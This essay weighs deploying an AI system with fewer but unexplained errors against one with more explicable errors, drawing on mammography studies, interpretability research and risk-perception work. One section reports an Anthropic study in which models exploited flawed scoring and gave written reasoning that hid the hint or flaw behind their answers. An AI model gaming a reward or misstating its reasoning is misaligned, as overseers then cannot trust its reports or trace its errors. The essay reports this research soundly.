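# Fewer errors or explicable errors: how to weigh the two when deploying AI

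## The choice between fewer errors and explicable errors

Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide which errors they will accept. The usual measure is the error rate, the share of cases in which a system gives a wrong or harmful result. But errors also differ in how well people understand them. Engineers can trace some failures to a cause, such as a type of input that the system handles badly, while others stay unexplained even after long investigation. The system with the fewest errors may be the one whose errors nobody can explain, and doctors, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what to do in that case.

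A hospital wants software to read 100,000 scans a year and is choosing between two hypothetical systems. System A makes 2,000 errors a year (2%), and its errors are explicable, meaning that people can find the cause and state it well enough to predict when the same error would happen again. System B makes 1,000 errors a year (1%), and its errors are inexplicable, meaning that competent investigators have looked for such a cause and have not found one, though they still may. Which system should the hospital deploy?

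The essay *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* starts from a similar question, which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most current AI, asked on Twitter in February 2020. Hinton told readers to imagine that they had cancer and could pick one of two surgeons. One was a human who cures 80% of patients. The other was an AI that cures 90% but is a "black box", unable to give any account of its own workings. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. The AI surgeon fails half as often as the human, just as B fails half as often as A. But Hinton compared a machine with a person, and the two differ in many ways besides how often they fail, so a comparison between two machines is cleaner.

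### Minimising expected harm

The simplest answer is to deploy whichever system does less expected harm, where

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × average harm per error.

If an average error does one unit of harm in either system, A does 100,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 2,000 units a year and B does 100,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000, so by this rule the hospital should deploy B. The formula doesn't include what caused the errors or whether anyone can explain them. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, takes a view close to this one in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He argues that careful testing should be enough for a medical model, much as people who plan around a weather forecast care whether it is right, not how the forecaster arrived at it. He makes an exception for automated decisions that deny people jobs, bail, loans or housing, where he wants the law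 to require a causal explanation.

Under the rule, A would still be the better choice if B's average error did more than twice as much harm as A's. Any case for A therefore depends on a factor of two, whether it comes from the harm per error, the number of errors that actually hurt someone, or changes in the numbers over the years.

A system that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if its errors are more serious. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, reviewed seven studies of software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), covering 447,676 examinations. Most of the studies counted errors as false positives, where the software flags a healthy woman, or false negatives, where it misses a cancer. For one widely used product, the balance between the two depended on the score at which an examination counts as suspicious.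 At a low cut-off, false positives made up about 72% of all examinations and missed cancers 0.02%. At a high cut-off, the figures were about 11% and 0.12%. Moving from the low to the high cut-off therefore removes most of the errors but multiplies the missed cancers by six. Here, A and B are assumed to make the same mix of errors, so that the average harm per error is equal and only the number and explicability of the errors differ.

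An average error rate also doesn't show which patients are harmed. The AI researcher Kate Crawford answered Hinton by asking about the 10% whom the AI surgeon fails, who might mostly be women or Black patients if the training data had left them out. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* argues that if the AI fails only on patients whom the human would also have failed, the AI is the better choice for everyone. If the two fail on different patients, a hospital can have fewer failures than with either surgeon alone by sending each patient to the one who does better with cases of that kind. Likewise, suppose that 700 of B's 1,000 errors fall on scans that A would also have misread. Choosing B then spares 1,300 patients and harms 300 whose scans A would have read correctly. The hospital could do better by dividing the scans between the two systems, but only if it knew in advance where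 each one fails.

### What makes a failure legible

Failure legibility is how far people can foresee a system's failures, notice them when they happen, and find their causes afterwards. People can easily have one of these abilities without the others. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a framework for spotting harms before anyone builds a system, scores how often users expect errors separately from how readily they can detect one. Drivers expect more mistakes from Google Maps off-road than on well-mapped roads, for instance, but that expectation does not by itself help them recognise a wrong turn.

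A mammography tool at Johns Hopkins shows that errors can be predictable across a group of patients yet hard to spot in a single case. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed up 24,427 screening examinations there. Among women who turned out not to have cancer, the tool gave its highest risk rating to 2.7% of those with no history of breast surgery or biopsy markers, 5.9% of those with past surgery, and 6.2% of those with biopsy clips, small markers that doctors leave in the breast. A radiologist who has read the patient's history can expect the extra false alarms, but it takes further tests to tell which alarms are false. Missed cancers were even harder to notice. Eighteen women received a cancer diagnosis after a negative screen, a median of 239 days later, and in 15 of those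 cases the AI had either rated the whole examination low-risk or marked a different part of the breast. Radiologists had read all of these scans and missed the cancers too.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the explanation came too late. The company's chatbot models had begun mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No one had foreseen this, and a single "little goblin" in an answer looked harmless. Staff first saw the pattern when they searched for verbal tics after users complained about an overfamiliar manner. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of one model. Months later they found the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, OpenAI had scored answers for how well they fitted that personality,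 and the scoring tended to favour answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. The habit then spread to answers outside the personality. OpenAI's next model was already in training by the time the company understood this, and that model mentioned goblins too.

People can also notice an error without having predicted it or knowing where it came from. When a chatbot recommends eating rocks, for example, nearly every reader sees the error at once.

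### Legible errors and human-like errors

Schneier and Sanders (2025), who cite the rock-eating advice in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, think that the oddness of AI errors matters more than their number. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired, they often admit that they do not know, and someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. Institutions have built their checks around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on. The language models of early 2025, by contrast, made errors at seemingly random points and with full confidence.

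A human-like error is one that a reasonable person might have made in the same case. Such errors are often easier to foresee and catch, for the reasons Schneier and Sanders give, so people readily assume that strange errors are inexplicable, but the goblins show that a strange error can be explained. A human copywriter would not start mentioning gremlins because of a scoring rule for a different personality, yet OpenAI could state the cause, test it against the data and remove the scoring rule from later training.

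An ordinary-looking error can also lack a known cause. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 14 radiologists to examine 15 breast cancers that a commercial AI had missed and 11 that human readers had missed. The AI's misses were small, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm for the human misses. In 29% of their readings of the AI's misses, the radiologists reported no visible lesion, even though they knew that the cases were probably difficult. A competent person might well make the same errors, although at least one radiologist had flagged each of these cancers in earlier studies. But the 14 readers agreed so little about what they saw that the study could not identify specific features behind the misses. Knowing that the missed cancers were, as a group, small and faint does not let a hospital predict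 which small, faint cancer the software will miss next, so it does not make the errors explicable. The study examined the images but not the inside of the model, so a deeper investigation might still find a cause.

### Opaque systems

An AI system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) mention that a system can be opaque because its users lack technical knowledge, or because companies or governments keep parts of it secret. They also describe a deeper source of opacity, a mismatch between the way people reason and the mathematics of machine learning.

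Large neural networks are opaque in this deeper way. Such a network is in effect one enormous formula, full of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from initial values and changing them step by step so that the network's answers come closer to the right ones in a large set of examples. The engineers end up with a set of numbers that works, but no account of why it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this to gardening: a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works.

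Engineers can inspect every weight in a network, but they can't simply read off what each unit does, because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. Researchers who trace a computation through the network may find one pathway behind a behaviour and overlook others. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish not knowing what patterns a trained network relies on when it gives an answer from not knowing how training produced that network. Even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how it produced the network, because small differences in the starting weights or the data can lead to very different results.

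An opaque system can still make explicable errors. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing outputs and training scores, without fully understanding how the network works, and a hospital can establish that biopsy clips are associated with false alarms by counting how often the two occur together. System A may therefore be a neural network too, as long as people can find the causes of its errors. Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs, presumably makes those causes easier to find, though researchers dispute whether it reduces accuracy.

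### How legibility could change the cost of a failure

The expected-harm rule counts an error the same whether or not anyone understands it. Writers on opacity have named many reasons to doubt that this is right. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists unpredictability, lower trust, possible negligence and weaker human control, and Hatherley and colleagues record worries about hidden errors and blurred responsibility. For the choice between A and B, there are five ways in which legibility might change what a failure costs:

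- An accident is a signal about accidents to come. An error that nobody can explain might change the estimate of future harm by more than an explained one does, or by less.
- Repair may be possible once engineers know a cause, in which case A's 2,000 errors this year need not be 2,000 next year.
- Catching an error before it does harm may be easier for staff who know where to look.
- Trust affects whether doctors and patients use a system at all, and how closely they check it. B's lower error rate helps nobody if the radiologists switch B off.
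- Answerability is the question of who owes an injured patient an explanation or compensation, and whether anyone can settle that without knowing what went wrong.

All five concern consequences, which the hospital could in principle measure. One could also hold that an inexplicable harm is worse in itself, so that a patient injured by B has suffered a worse harm than a patient with the same injury from A, even if the difference has no further consequences. That claim bears on a dispute in medical ethics between London, who puts accuracy first in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, and critics who defend interpretability. In the formula, it would be an extra weight on each of B's errors. At a weight of two, B's 1,000 errors count as much as A's 2,000. At any higher weight, the hospital should choose A, even if legibility prevented no injuries.

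## Whether explicable failures cost accuracy

The hospital has to choose between A and B only if it can't get a system with B's error rate and A's explicable errors. Many people assume that it can't. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), give the usual reason, which is that transparent methods capture fewer of the complicated relationships between inputs and outputs, so the most accurate methods are often the least transparent. They acknowledge that the trade-off varies with the setting. Others doubt that it exists for many practical problems.

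### Rudin's argument for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the best-known case against the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants designers to restrict the form of a model so that people can follow it, for example by allowing it only a few rules. She argues mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of past arrests. She claims that if the columns are well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict no better than a short list of rules.

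Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares it with a three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can trace an error by the short model to the rule that caused it. The long COMPAS questionnaire also introduces typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

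COMPAS is a weak test of whether complex models are more accurate, though, because it is opaque due to its owner's secrecy. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning and that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Her work on failures in New York City's power grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The bigger gains came from reading the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data had come from. After the team reprocessed the data, the most accurate models it found were simple. Comparisons on fixed datasets, including all those below, leave out the gains from using results to improve the data.

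Simple models do take more work to build. The program that finds a short rule list looks for the one that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy the designer will give up to save one rule. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Searches of this kind can be extremely slow in the worst case, although the three-rule model took under a minute. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which aim for the smallest models took significantly longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, they also found no reliable way to tell from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best, so an organisation has to try several.

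### Comparisons before 2025

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of opaque and interpretable models on two public problems, predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. It tested three opaque models, all large collections of decision trees, and four interpretable ones: a single decision tree and three kinds of weighted sum. On both problems the best opaque model was correct about 89% of the time and the best interpretable model about 88%. The interpretable model therefore made roughly 12 errors for every 11 by the opaque one, whereas A makes two for every one of B's.

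The gap was wider on a measure closer to how a tax office would use the house model. Assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also checked how many houses in each model's top-scoring quarter belonged in the expensive group. For the best opaque model, 85% did, compared with 78% for the best interpretable one. The two kinds of model tied on the student data.

They also asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output for a particular student or house. On average, people did as well with the opaque models as with the interpretable ones. Some who saw a decision tree wrongly assumed that the factor at the top of the diagram was the most important. Users may therefore be unable to predict a simple model's outputs, though engineers can still use its rules to trace an error afterwards.

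Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp made a much broader comparison, using 90 datasets. They limited simple models to seven elements, such as rules or coefficients, because people can hold only about that many things in mind. On each dataset, they compared the accuracy of the best simple model with that of the best opaque one. The opaque model was more accurate on 69% of the datasets, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. Its lead tended to be larger where no straight line could separate the two classes, and smaller where much of the data was irrelevant noise. A popular account, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reverses this result, giving "almost 70 percent" instead of 31% as the share of datasets on which a simple model was no less accurate.

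Seven elements is a severe limit, and less restricted models are more accurate. A generalised additive model fits a separate curve to each column of data and adds up the curves' values, so an engineer can see how much each column contributed to an error. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

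### Comparisons from 2026

All of that work predates the newest opaque models for tables. Interpretable models still do well against the older opaque ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares six methods on 24 real datasets. LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, was the most accurate. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that also has terms for some pairs of columns, came close behind. RuleFit and Krishnamoorthy's own IAIML-R produce much shorter models, made of rules or patterns. The table converts these methods' average accuracy into errors per 100,000 cases.

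| Method | Errors per 100,000 cases | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (opaque) | 12,150 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 12,590 | 2,278 |
| IAIML-R | 13,190 | 140 |
| RuleFit | 13,400 | 133 |

The EBM made about 4% more errors than LightGBM, and RuleFit made about 10% more. An inspector can check the whole EBM, but only by reading more than 2,000 table entries.

Opaque models have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that learns from huge numbers of artificial tables and can make predictions on a new table without further training. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google with about 400 million weights. On *TabArena*, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, the model did better than automated systems that tune and combine many models for each dataset.

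For every method, the benchmark reports how much error a user could avoid by switching to whichever method is best on each dataset, which is the average of

1 − (error of the best method ÷ error of this method).

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports, for 99 methods, the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the best method for each dataset replaced it. This is 3.3% for LimiX-2, one of the leading foundation models, 17.1% for a tuned LightGBM, 20.6% for a tuned EBM and 33.8% for tuned linear models, which are weighted sums of the columns. If these averages held on a dataset where the best method makes 1,000 errors, LimiX-2 would make about 1,030, LightGBM 1,210, the EBM 1,260 and the linear model 1,510. The conversion is rough because the benchmark measures error differently on different datasets, but it suggests that the EBM now makes about a fifth more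 errors than the best opaque models.

Simple models used to do well on small tabular datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on such data, but *TabArena* found that foundation models are at their best on smaller datasets. Rudin's claim has therefore weakened since 2018, though a gap as wide as the one between A and B would still be unusual on tabular data.

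### Images, language and agents

A scan's raw data are brightness values for millions of points. Unlike the columns of a typical table, these points have no meaning individually, because the same tumour falls on different points if the patient stands a centimetre to the left. An additive model with one curve for each point would therefore be useless. Adding terms for pairs of points doesn't solve the problem. An image with a million points has about 500 billion pairs, compared with 190 for a table with 20 columns, and a tumour's outline involves many more than two points at once.

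Language raises the same difficulty, since a word's effect depends on the words around it. "No sign of cancer" and "sign of cancer, no doubt" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as opening files and running programs, add a further difficulty, because each action changes what the system has to deal with next. No short list of rules performs competitively on any of these tasks. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge also concedes that an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option for medical images and chatbots.

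In the hospital's case, A is therefore almost certainly a neural network too. If its errors are easier to explain than B's, the reason must be how its makers built, tested and documented it.

### Legible failures from an opaque model

Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not by itself show that the values behind them conflict. The hospital's case is an example, because people can trace an opaque system's failure to its cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Rudin mentions researchers who noticed that their X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. She cites this as a danger of opaque models, but the researchers did find the cause.

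Finding the cause of a failure starts with a log, which should record the input, the output, the time, the model version and, for an agent, every action it took. If a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year at 100 megabytes each, the scans fill 10 terabytes, but the hospital has to store them anyway. Logs cost more when an agent handles private documents, because the organisation must keep and protect copies of everything the agent read.

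Investigators also need the exact model that failed, because vendors update their models and a new version may read the old scan correctly, leaving the original error unexplained. Storing the model is also cheap, since a network with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Keeping old hardware and software working costs more, and a hospital that rents its model over the internet depends on the vendor to do it.

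A model can give different answers to the same input. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result, and a busy server may group its work differently from one moment to the next. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a language model set to always pick the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). After they rewrote the software to keep the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 answers matched. The repeatable version was slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26.

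If engineers can repeat a model's run exactly, they can experiment on its failures. For example, they can erase a biopsy clip from a misread scan and run the model again. If the answer changes, and the same edit corrects other misread scans, they have found a cause that predicts further errors. This may still fail for B, whose errors might not follow any pattern that investigators think to test.

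Wide testing helps people foresee errors, at a considerable cost in labelled cases. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

cases. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that comes to about 9,500 scans. If the hospital wants separate figures for 20 combinations of scanner and patient group, it needs 190,000, nearly two years' supply, each with a confirmed diagnosis. It would then know where B errs most, though still not why.

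The hospital can act on that knowledge by having the system refuse cases unlike those in its tests, though the system will then read fewer scans. Suppose B passes 10,000 unusual scans a year to radiologists, and 300 of its 1,000 errors would have been among them. B then makes 700 errors on the other 90,000 scans, a rate of about 0.8%. The total number of errors falls only if the radiologists misread fewer than 3% of the scans they receive, and the hospital has to pay for 10,000 more human readings. The benefit of refusal is also limited by how well the software identifies unusual scans.

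### A model's own account of its reasons

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which seems to be an easier way to get an explanation, and many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. But a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. Training typically rewards correct answers and text that people find convincing, and a model can get both rewards with a plausible explanation that omits the factor that decided its answer.

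Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

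A second experiment tested a fault closer to the kind an investigator would look for. The team trained models on tasks whose scoring was deliberately flawed, giving full marks for certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time, so someone who read only that reasoning would almost always have missed the cause.

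Rudin criticizes a different kind of explanation, in which engineers build a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, she points out, it misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and even where the two agree they may rely on different factors. Both kinds of explanation can still suggest possible causes to test. If B came with a written reason for each reading, the hospital could test that reason as it would test the biopsy clip, by changing the supposed cause and running the scan again.

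## What an unexplained failure says about failures to come

Suppose engineers rerun one of B's misread scans, edit it in every way they can think of and still find no cause. The hospital may still learn something from the failure, because certain hidden faults would make failures like it more common. An accident's signal value is how much it changes the estimate of how likely or how bad future accidents are. Psychologists found around 1980 that people react strongly to accidents with a high signal value, even if few people die. Whether that reaction is reasonable depends on probabilities that the hospital can at least roughly estimate.

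### Accidents as signals

Risk analysts of that period wanted a formula for an accident's cost to society so that they could decide how to divide a safety budget. Many proposed that the cost of an accident with N deaths grows as N^α, with α greater than 1, so that one accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each. At α = 1.2, it counts for as much as about 250 single-death accidents. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no formula based on N alone can work. Any such formula gives an accident without deaths a cost of zero, yet some such accidents have changed whole industries.

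They argued that such formulas leave out the possibility that an accident is a sign of future trouble. An accident that does little direct harm can still have enormous consequences if it leads people to expect more accidents, or worse ones.

In one study by the same team, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. The researchers wrote five to involve familiar, well-understood processes and five to suggest that something new had gone wrong and might go wrong again.

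| Familiar process | Deaths | Possible new danger | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus skids on ice and leaves the road | 27 | Partial reactor meltdown, with radiation escaping only inside the plant | 1 |
| Dam collapses | 40 | Botulism in a well-known brand of food | 2 |
| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway | 600 | Steering fails in a new model of car | 3 |
| Hundred-year flood | 2,700 | DNA laboratory workers catch a mysterious illness | 10 |
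| Meteorite hits a stadium | 4,000 | Jet engine falls off during take-off | 300 |

The accidents on the left kill 7,367 people and those on the right 316. The women's ratings of suffering and grief closely followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, how many people ought to hear about the accident and how much effort should go into finding its cause depended less on the number of deaths than on how much the accident revealed about the danger. People learn little about other buses from one that skids on ice, but a badly designed steering system threatens everyone who drives that model. With only 21 raters and ten accidents, the study can show that people respond to this kind of information, but it can hardly show how strongly.

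A larger study linked signal value to two qualities that researchers had already found to underlie people's judgements of risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, whose effects are delayed or hard to observe, and which neither scientists nor the people exposed to them seem to understand. Around 1980, nuclear reactors scored high on both, dams and commercial aviation mainly on dread, and microwave ovens mainly on unknown risk. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident with one or two deaths for each of 30 hazards, and to rate how far it "serves as a warning signal for society". Average signal value correlated .71 with unknown risk, .58 with dread and .92 with the two combined, so unknown risk alone accounted for about 50% of the variation and dread alone for about 34%. Signal value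 also correlated .94 with how serious the students thought the accident was overall, although the number of deaths was the same for every hazard.

These correlations are between averages, which hide most of the disagreement among raters. When the same team analyzed 95 people's ratings of 30 hazards, dread correlated .68 with riskiness across the hazards' average ratings, but only about .19 across individuals' ratings of a single hazard. The students also rated whole technologies, not particular accidents with or without a known cause. The results suggest that people would find an unexplained error by B more alarming than an explained one by A, but nobody in the study made that comparison.

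*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 survey with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. People ranked the 30 activities and technologies in almost the same order as before. Dread and uncertainty still explained the pattern, though dread had more influence than in 1978. Nuclear power ranked second to handguns in perceived risk, with a score more than three times that of X-rays. The new survey did not ask about signal value, so it did not retest the correlations found among the 78 students.

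### Three Mile Island

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor's core melted, prompted much of this research. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, judged that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors around the world. Not all of the industry's later decline was due to the accident, because American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed.

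Slovic (1987) argues in *Perception of Risk* that a small accident in a poorly understood system can alarm the whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train wreck, by contrast, may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains.

Investigators found out what went wrong at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A light in the control room misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed, and they then cut back the emergency cooling because they believed the reactor had too much water. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a stuck valve in 1977. That reactor was running at low power and was not harmed, and the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile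 Island. The explanation was alarming because the same failure could happen at other plants of that design. An explanation is reassuring only when the cause is confined to one place or someone can remove it.

People also drew opposite conclusions from the accident, neither of them absurd. Some opponents of nuclear power thought it proved that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while some supporters thought it proved that the safety systems worked, since the containment had held.

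Public alarm is also a poor measure of signal value because most people learn about an accident from others. Kasperson and colleagues describe a chain of scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of whom passes on part of what they heard and adds an interpretation. They call the result social amplification, although the chain can also make a danger seem smaller, as with indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. The filtering can begin with the experts. When the US Environmental Protection Agency acted against the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on traces in food and groundwater. It knew that leaded petrol was another significant source, but from the start the public heard about the chemical in food and water rather than in the air.

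Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is a "true" risk which public reactions distort. They are right that the reactions have real costs, and that estimates which leave those costs out are too low. But the number of scans that B will misread next year doesn't depend on what anyone believes about B, and the hospital needs to estimate that number separately. (Whether policy should follow public fear is a moral question as well.)

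An accident can even make a technology seem less mysterious. For *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) ran surveys shortly before and after the reactor accident of April 1986. After the accident, people dreaded nuclear power more, but they also rated its risks as better known and less severe. The samples were small, so these changes are only suggestive.

### How much one failure should change the estimate

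Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of a reasonable reaction:

odds of a defect after the failure = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the failure is if the defect exists than if it doesn't.

The hospital's main worry is common-cause failure, in which one defect produces many failures, for example in every copy of the same model. B might have a defect that makes it misread thousands of scans once the scanners get a software update. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of such a defect at 1%. During the first year, B clears a scan with a tumour that any radiologist would have seen, and nobody can find out why. The chance of an unexplained failure like this within a year is 40% if B has the defect and 2% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 20.

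The odds of a defect were 1 to 99 before the failure. They are now 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20 ÷ 119, or about 17%.

If investigators trace the same failure to an ordinary cause, such as a clerk who attached the wrong patient's scan, the probability of a defect stays near 1%. Clerks make this mistake equally often whether or not B has a defect, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If investigators trace the failure to the defect itself, as the commission did at Three Mile Island, the probability is close to 100%. If the failure remains unexplained, the probability is somewhere in between, and the hospital has good reason to worry but doesn't know what to fix.

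Most of B's errors are much weaker signals than this one, because the hospital expects B to make 1,000 inexplicable errors a year even without the defect. If the defect would raise that total to 1,100, an error on any given scan is only 1.1 times as likely with it, and a single error raises the probability of the defect from 1% to 1.1%. A whole year's count would be more informative. Chance alone moves a yearly total of about 1,000 up or down by roughly 30, so a total of 1,100 would be hard to attribute to chance.

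The figures of 1% and 20 are invented, and the answer depends heavily on both. The table gives the probability of a defect after one unexplained failure.

| Probability before | Failure 2 times likelier with defect | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 84% |

People who start from 0.1% and people who start from 5% can agree on everything about the failure and still end up at 2% and 51%. This is one way both sides could feel that Three Mile Island had proved them right. A hospital can narrow the range by checking, for instance, how many similar products turned out to have a serious hidden defect in their first years of use.

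Whether a 17% chance of a defect is enough to give up B depends on how many errors the defect would add. Without the defect, B makes 1,000 fewer errors a year than A. If the defect would add 5,000 errors, the failure raises the expected addition from 50 (1% of 5,000) to about 840. B's expected total is then 1,840, still below A's 2,000. A defect that added more than about 5,950 errors would make A the better choice. At the original 1%, no defect could have done so, because even if B misread every scan, the expected addition would be only 990. One odd failure can therefore turn a possible defect that the hospital could reasonably ignore into a reason to choose A. These calculations assume that nobody notices the extra errors during the year and that A has no hidden defect. The second assumption favors A.

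The hospital should not, though, count signal value against B before anything has happened. If an odd failure would raise the probability of a defect, a year without one must lower it, in this case from 1% to about 0.6%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two revised probabilities average exactly 1%, so the original estimate already includes the possibility of bad news. When choosing between A and B, the hospital should count a 1% chance of the defect against B, or 50 expected errors if the defect would add 5,000, without adding a further penalty for each error that nobody can explain.

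Legibility helps later, when the hospital has to react to a failure. If A fails oddly, the hospital can soon trace the failure to a clerical mistake or a known defect, and keep using A or switch it off accordingly. With B, it may have to either suspend a system that is probably sound or keep using one that may be about to misread thousands of scans. Regulators may make the first choice after an unexplained plane crash, by grounding every aircraft of that type.

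### What a good test record leaves open

The hospital has tested B and knows its overall error rate, but the test may have missed a rare kind of failure. As calculated earlier, about 9,500 scans are enough to measure a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points. A dangerous failure that occurs once in 20,000 scans has a 62% chance of not appearing in a test of that size, but would occur about five times a year in use.

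Statisticians have a simple rule for what the absence of a failure shows, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n,

which is why people call it the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this. If none of the 9,500 test scans produced the dangerous failure, it could still happen on up to 0.03% of scans, or about 32 times a year. To show with the same confidence that it happens at most once a year, the hospital would need 300,000 scans without a single case, which is three years' supply.

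The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that use will resemble testing. A common-cause defect can violate both assumptions. If the 9,500 scans came from five scanners, and the defect depends on the type of scanner, the hospital has in effect tested five cases. The approximation is too rough for so small a number, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%. If 45% of scanners set off the defect, the test would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of missing it. If the defect depends on a software update released after the test, the test could not have detected it.

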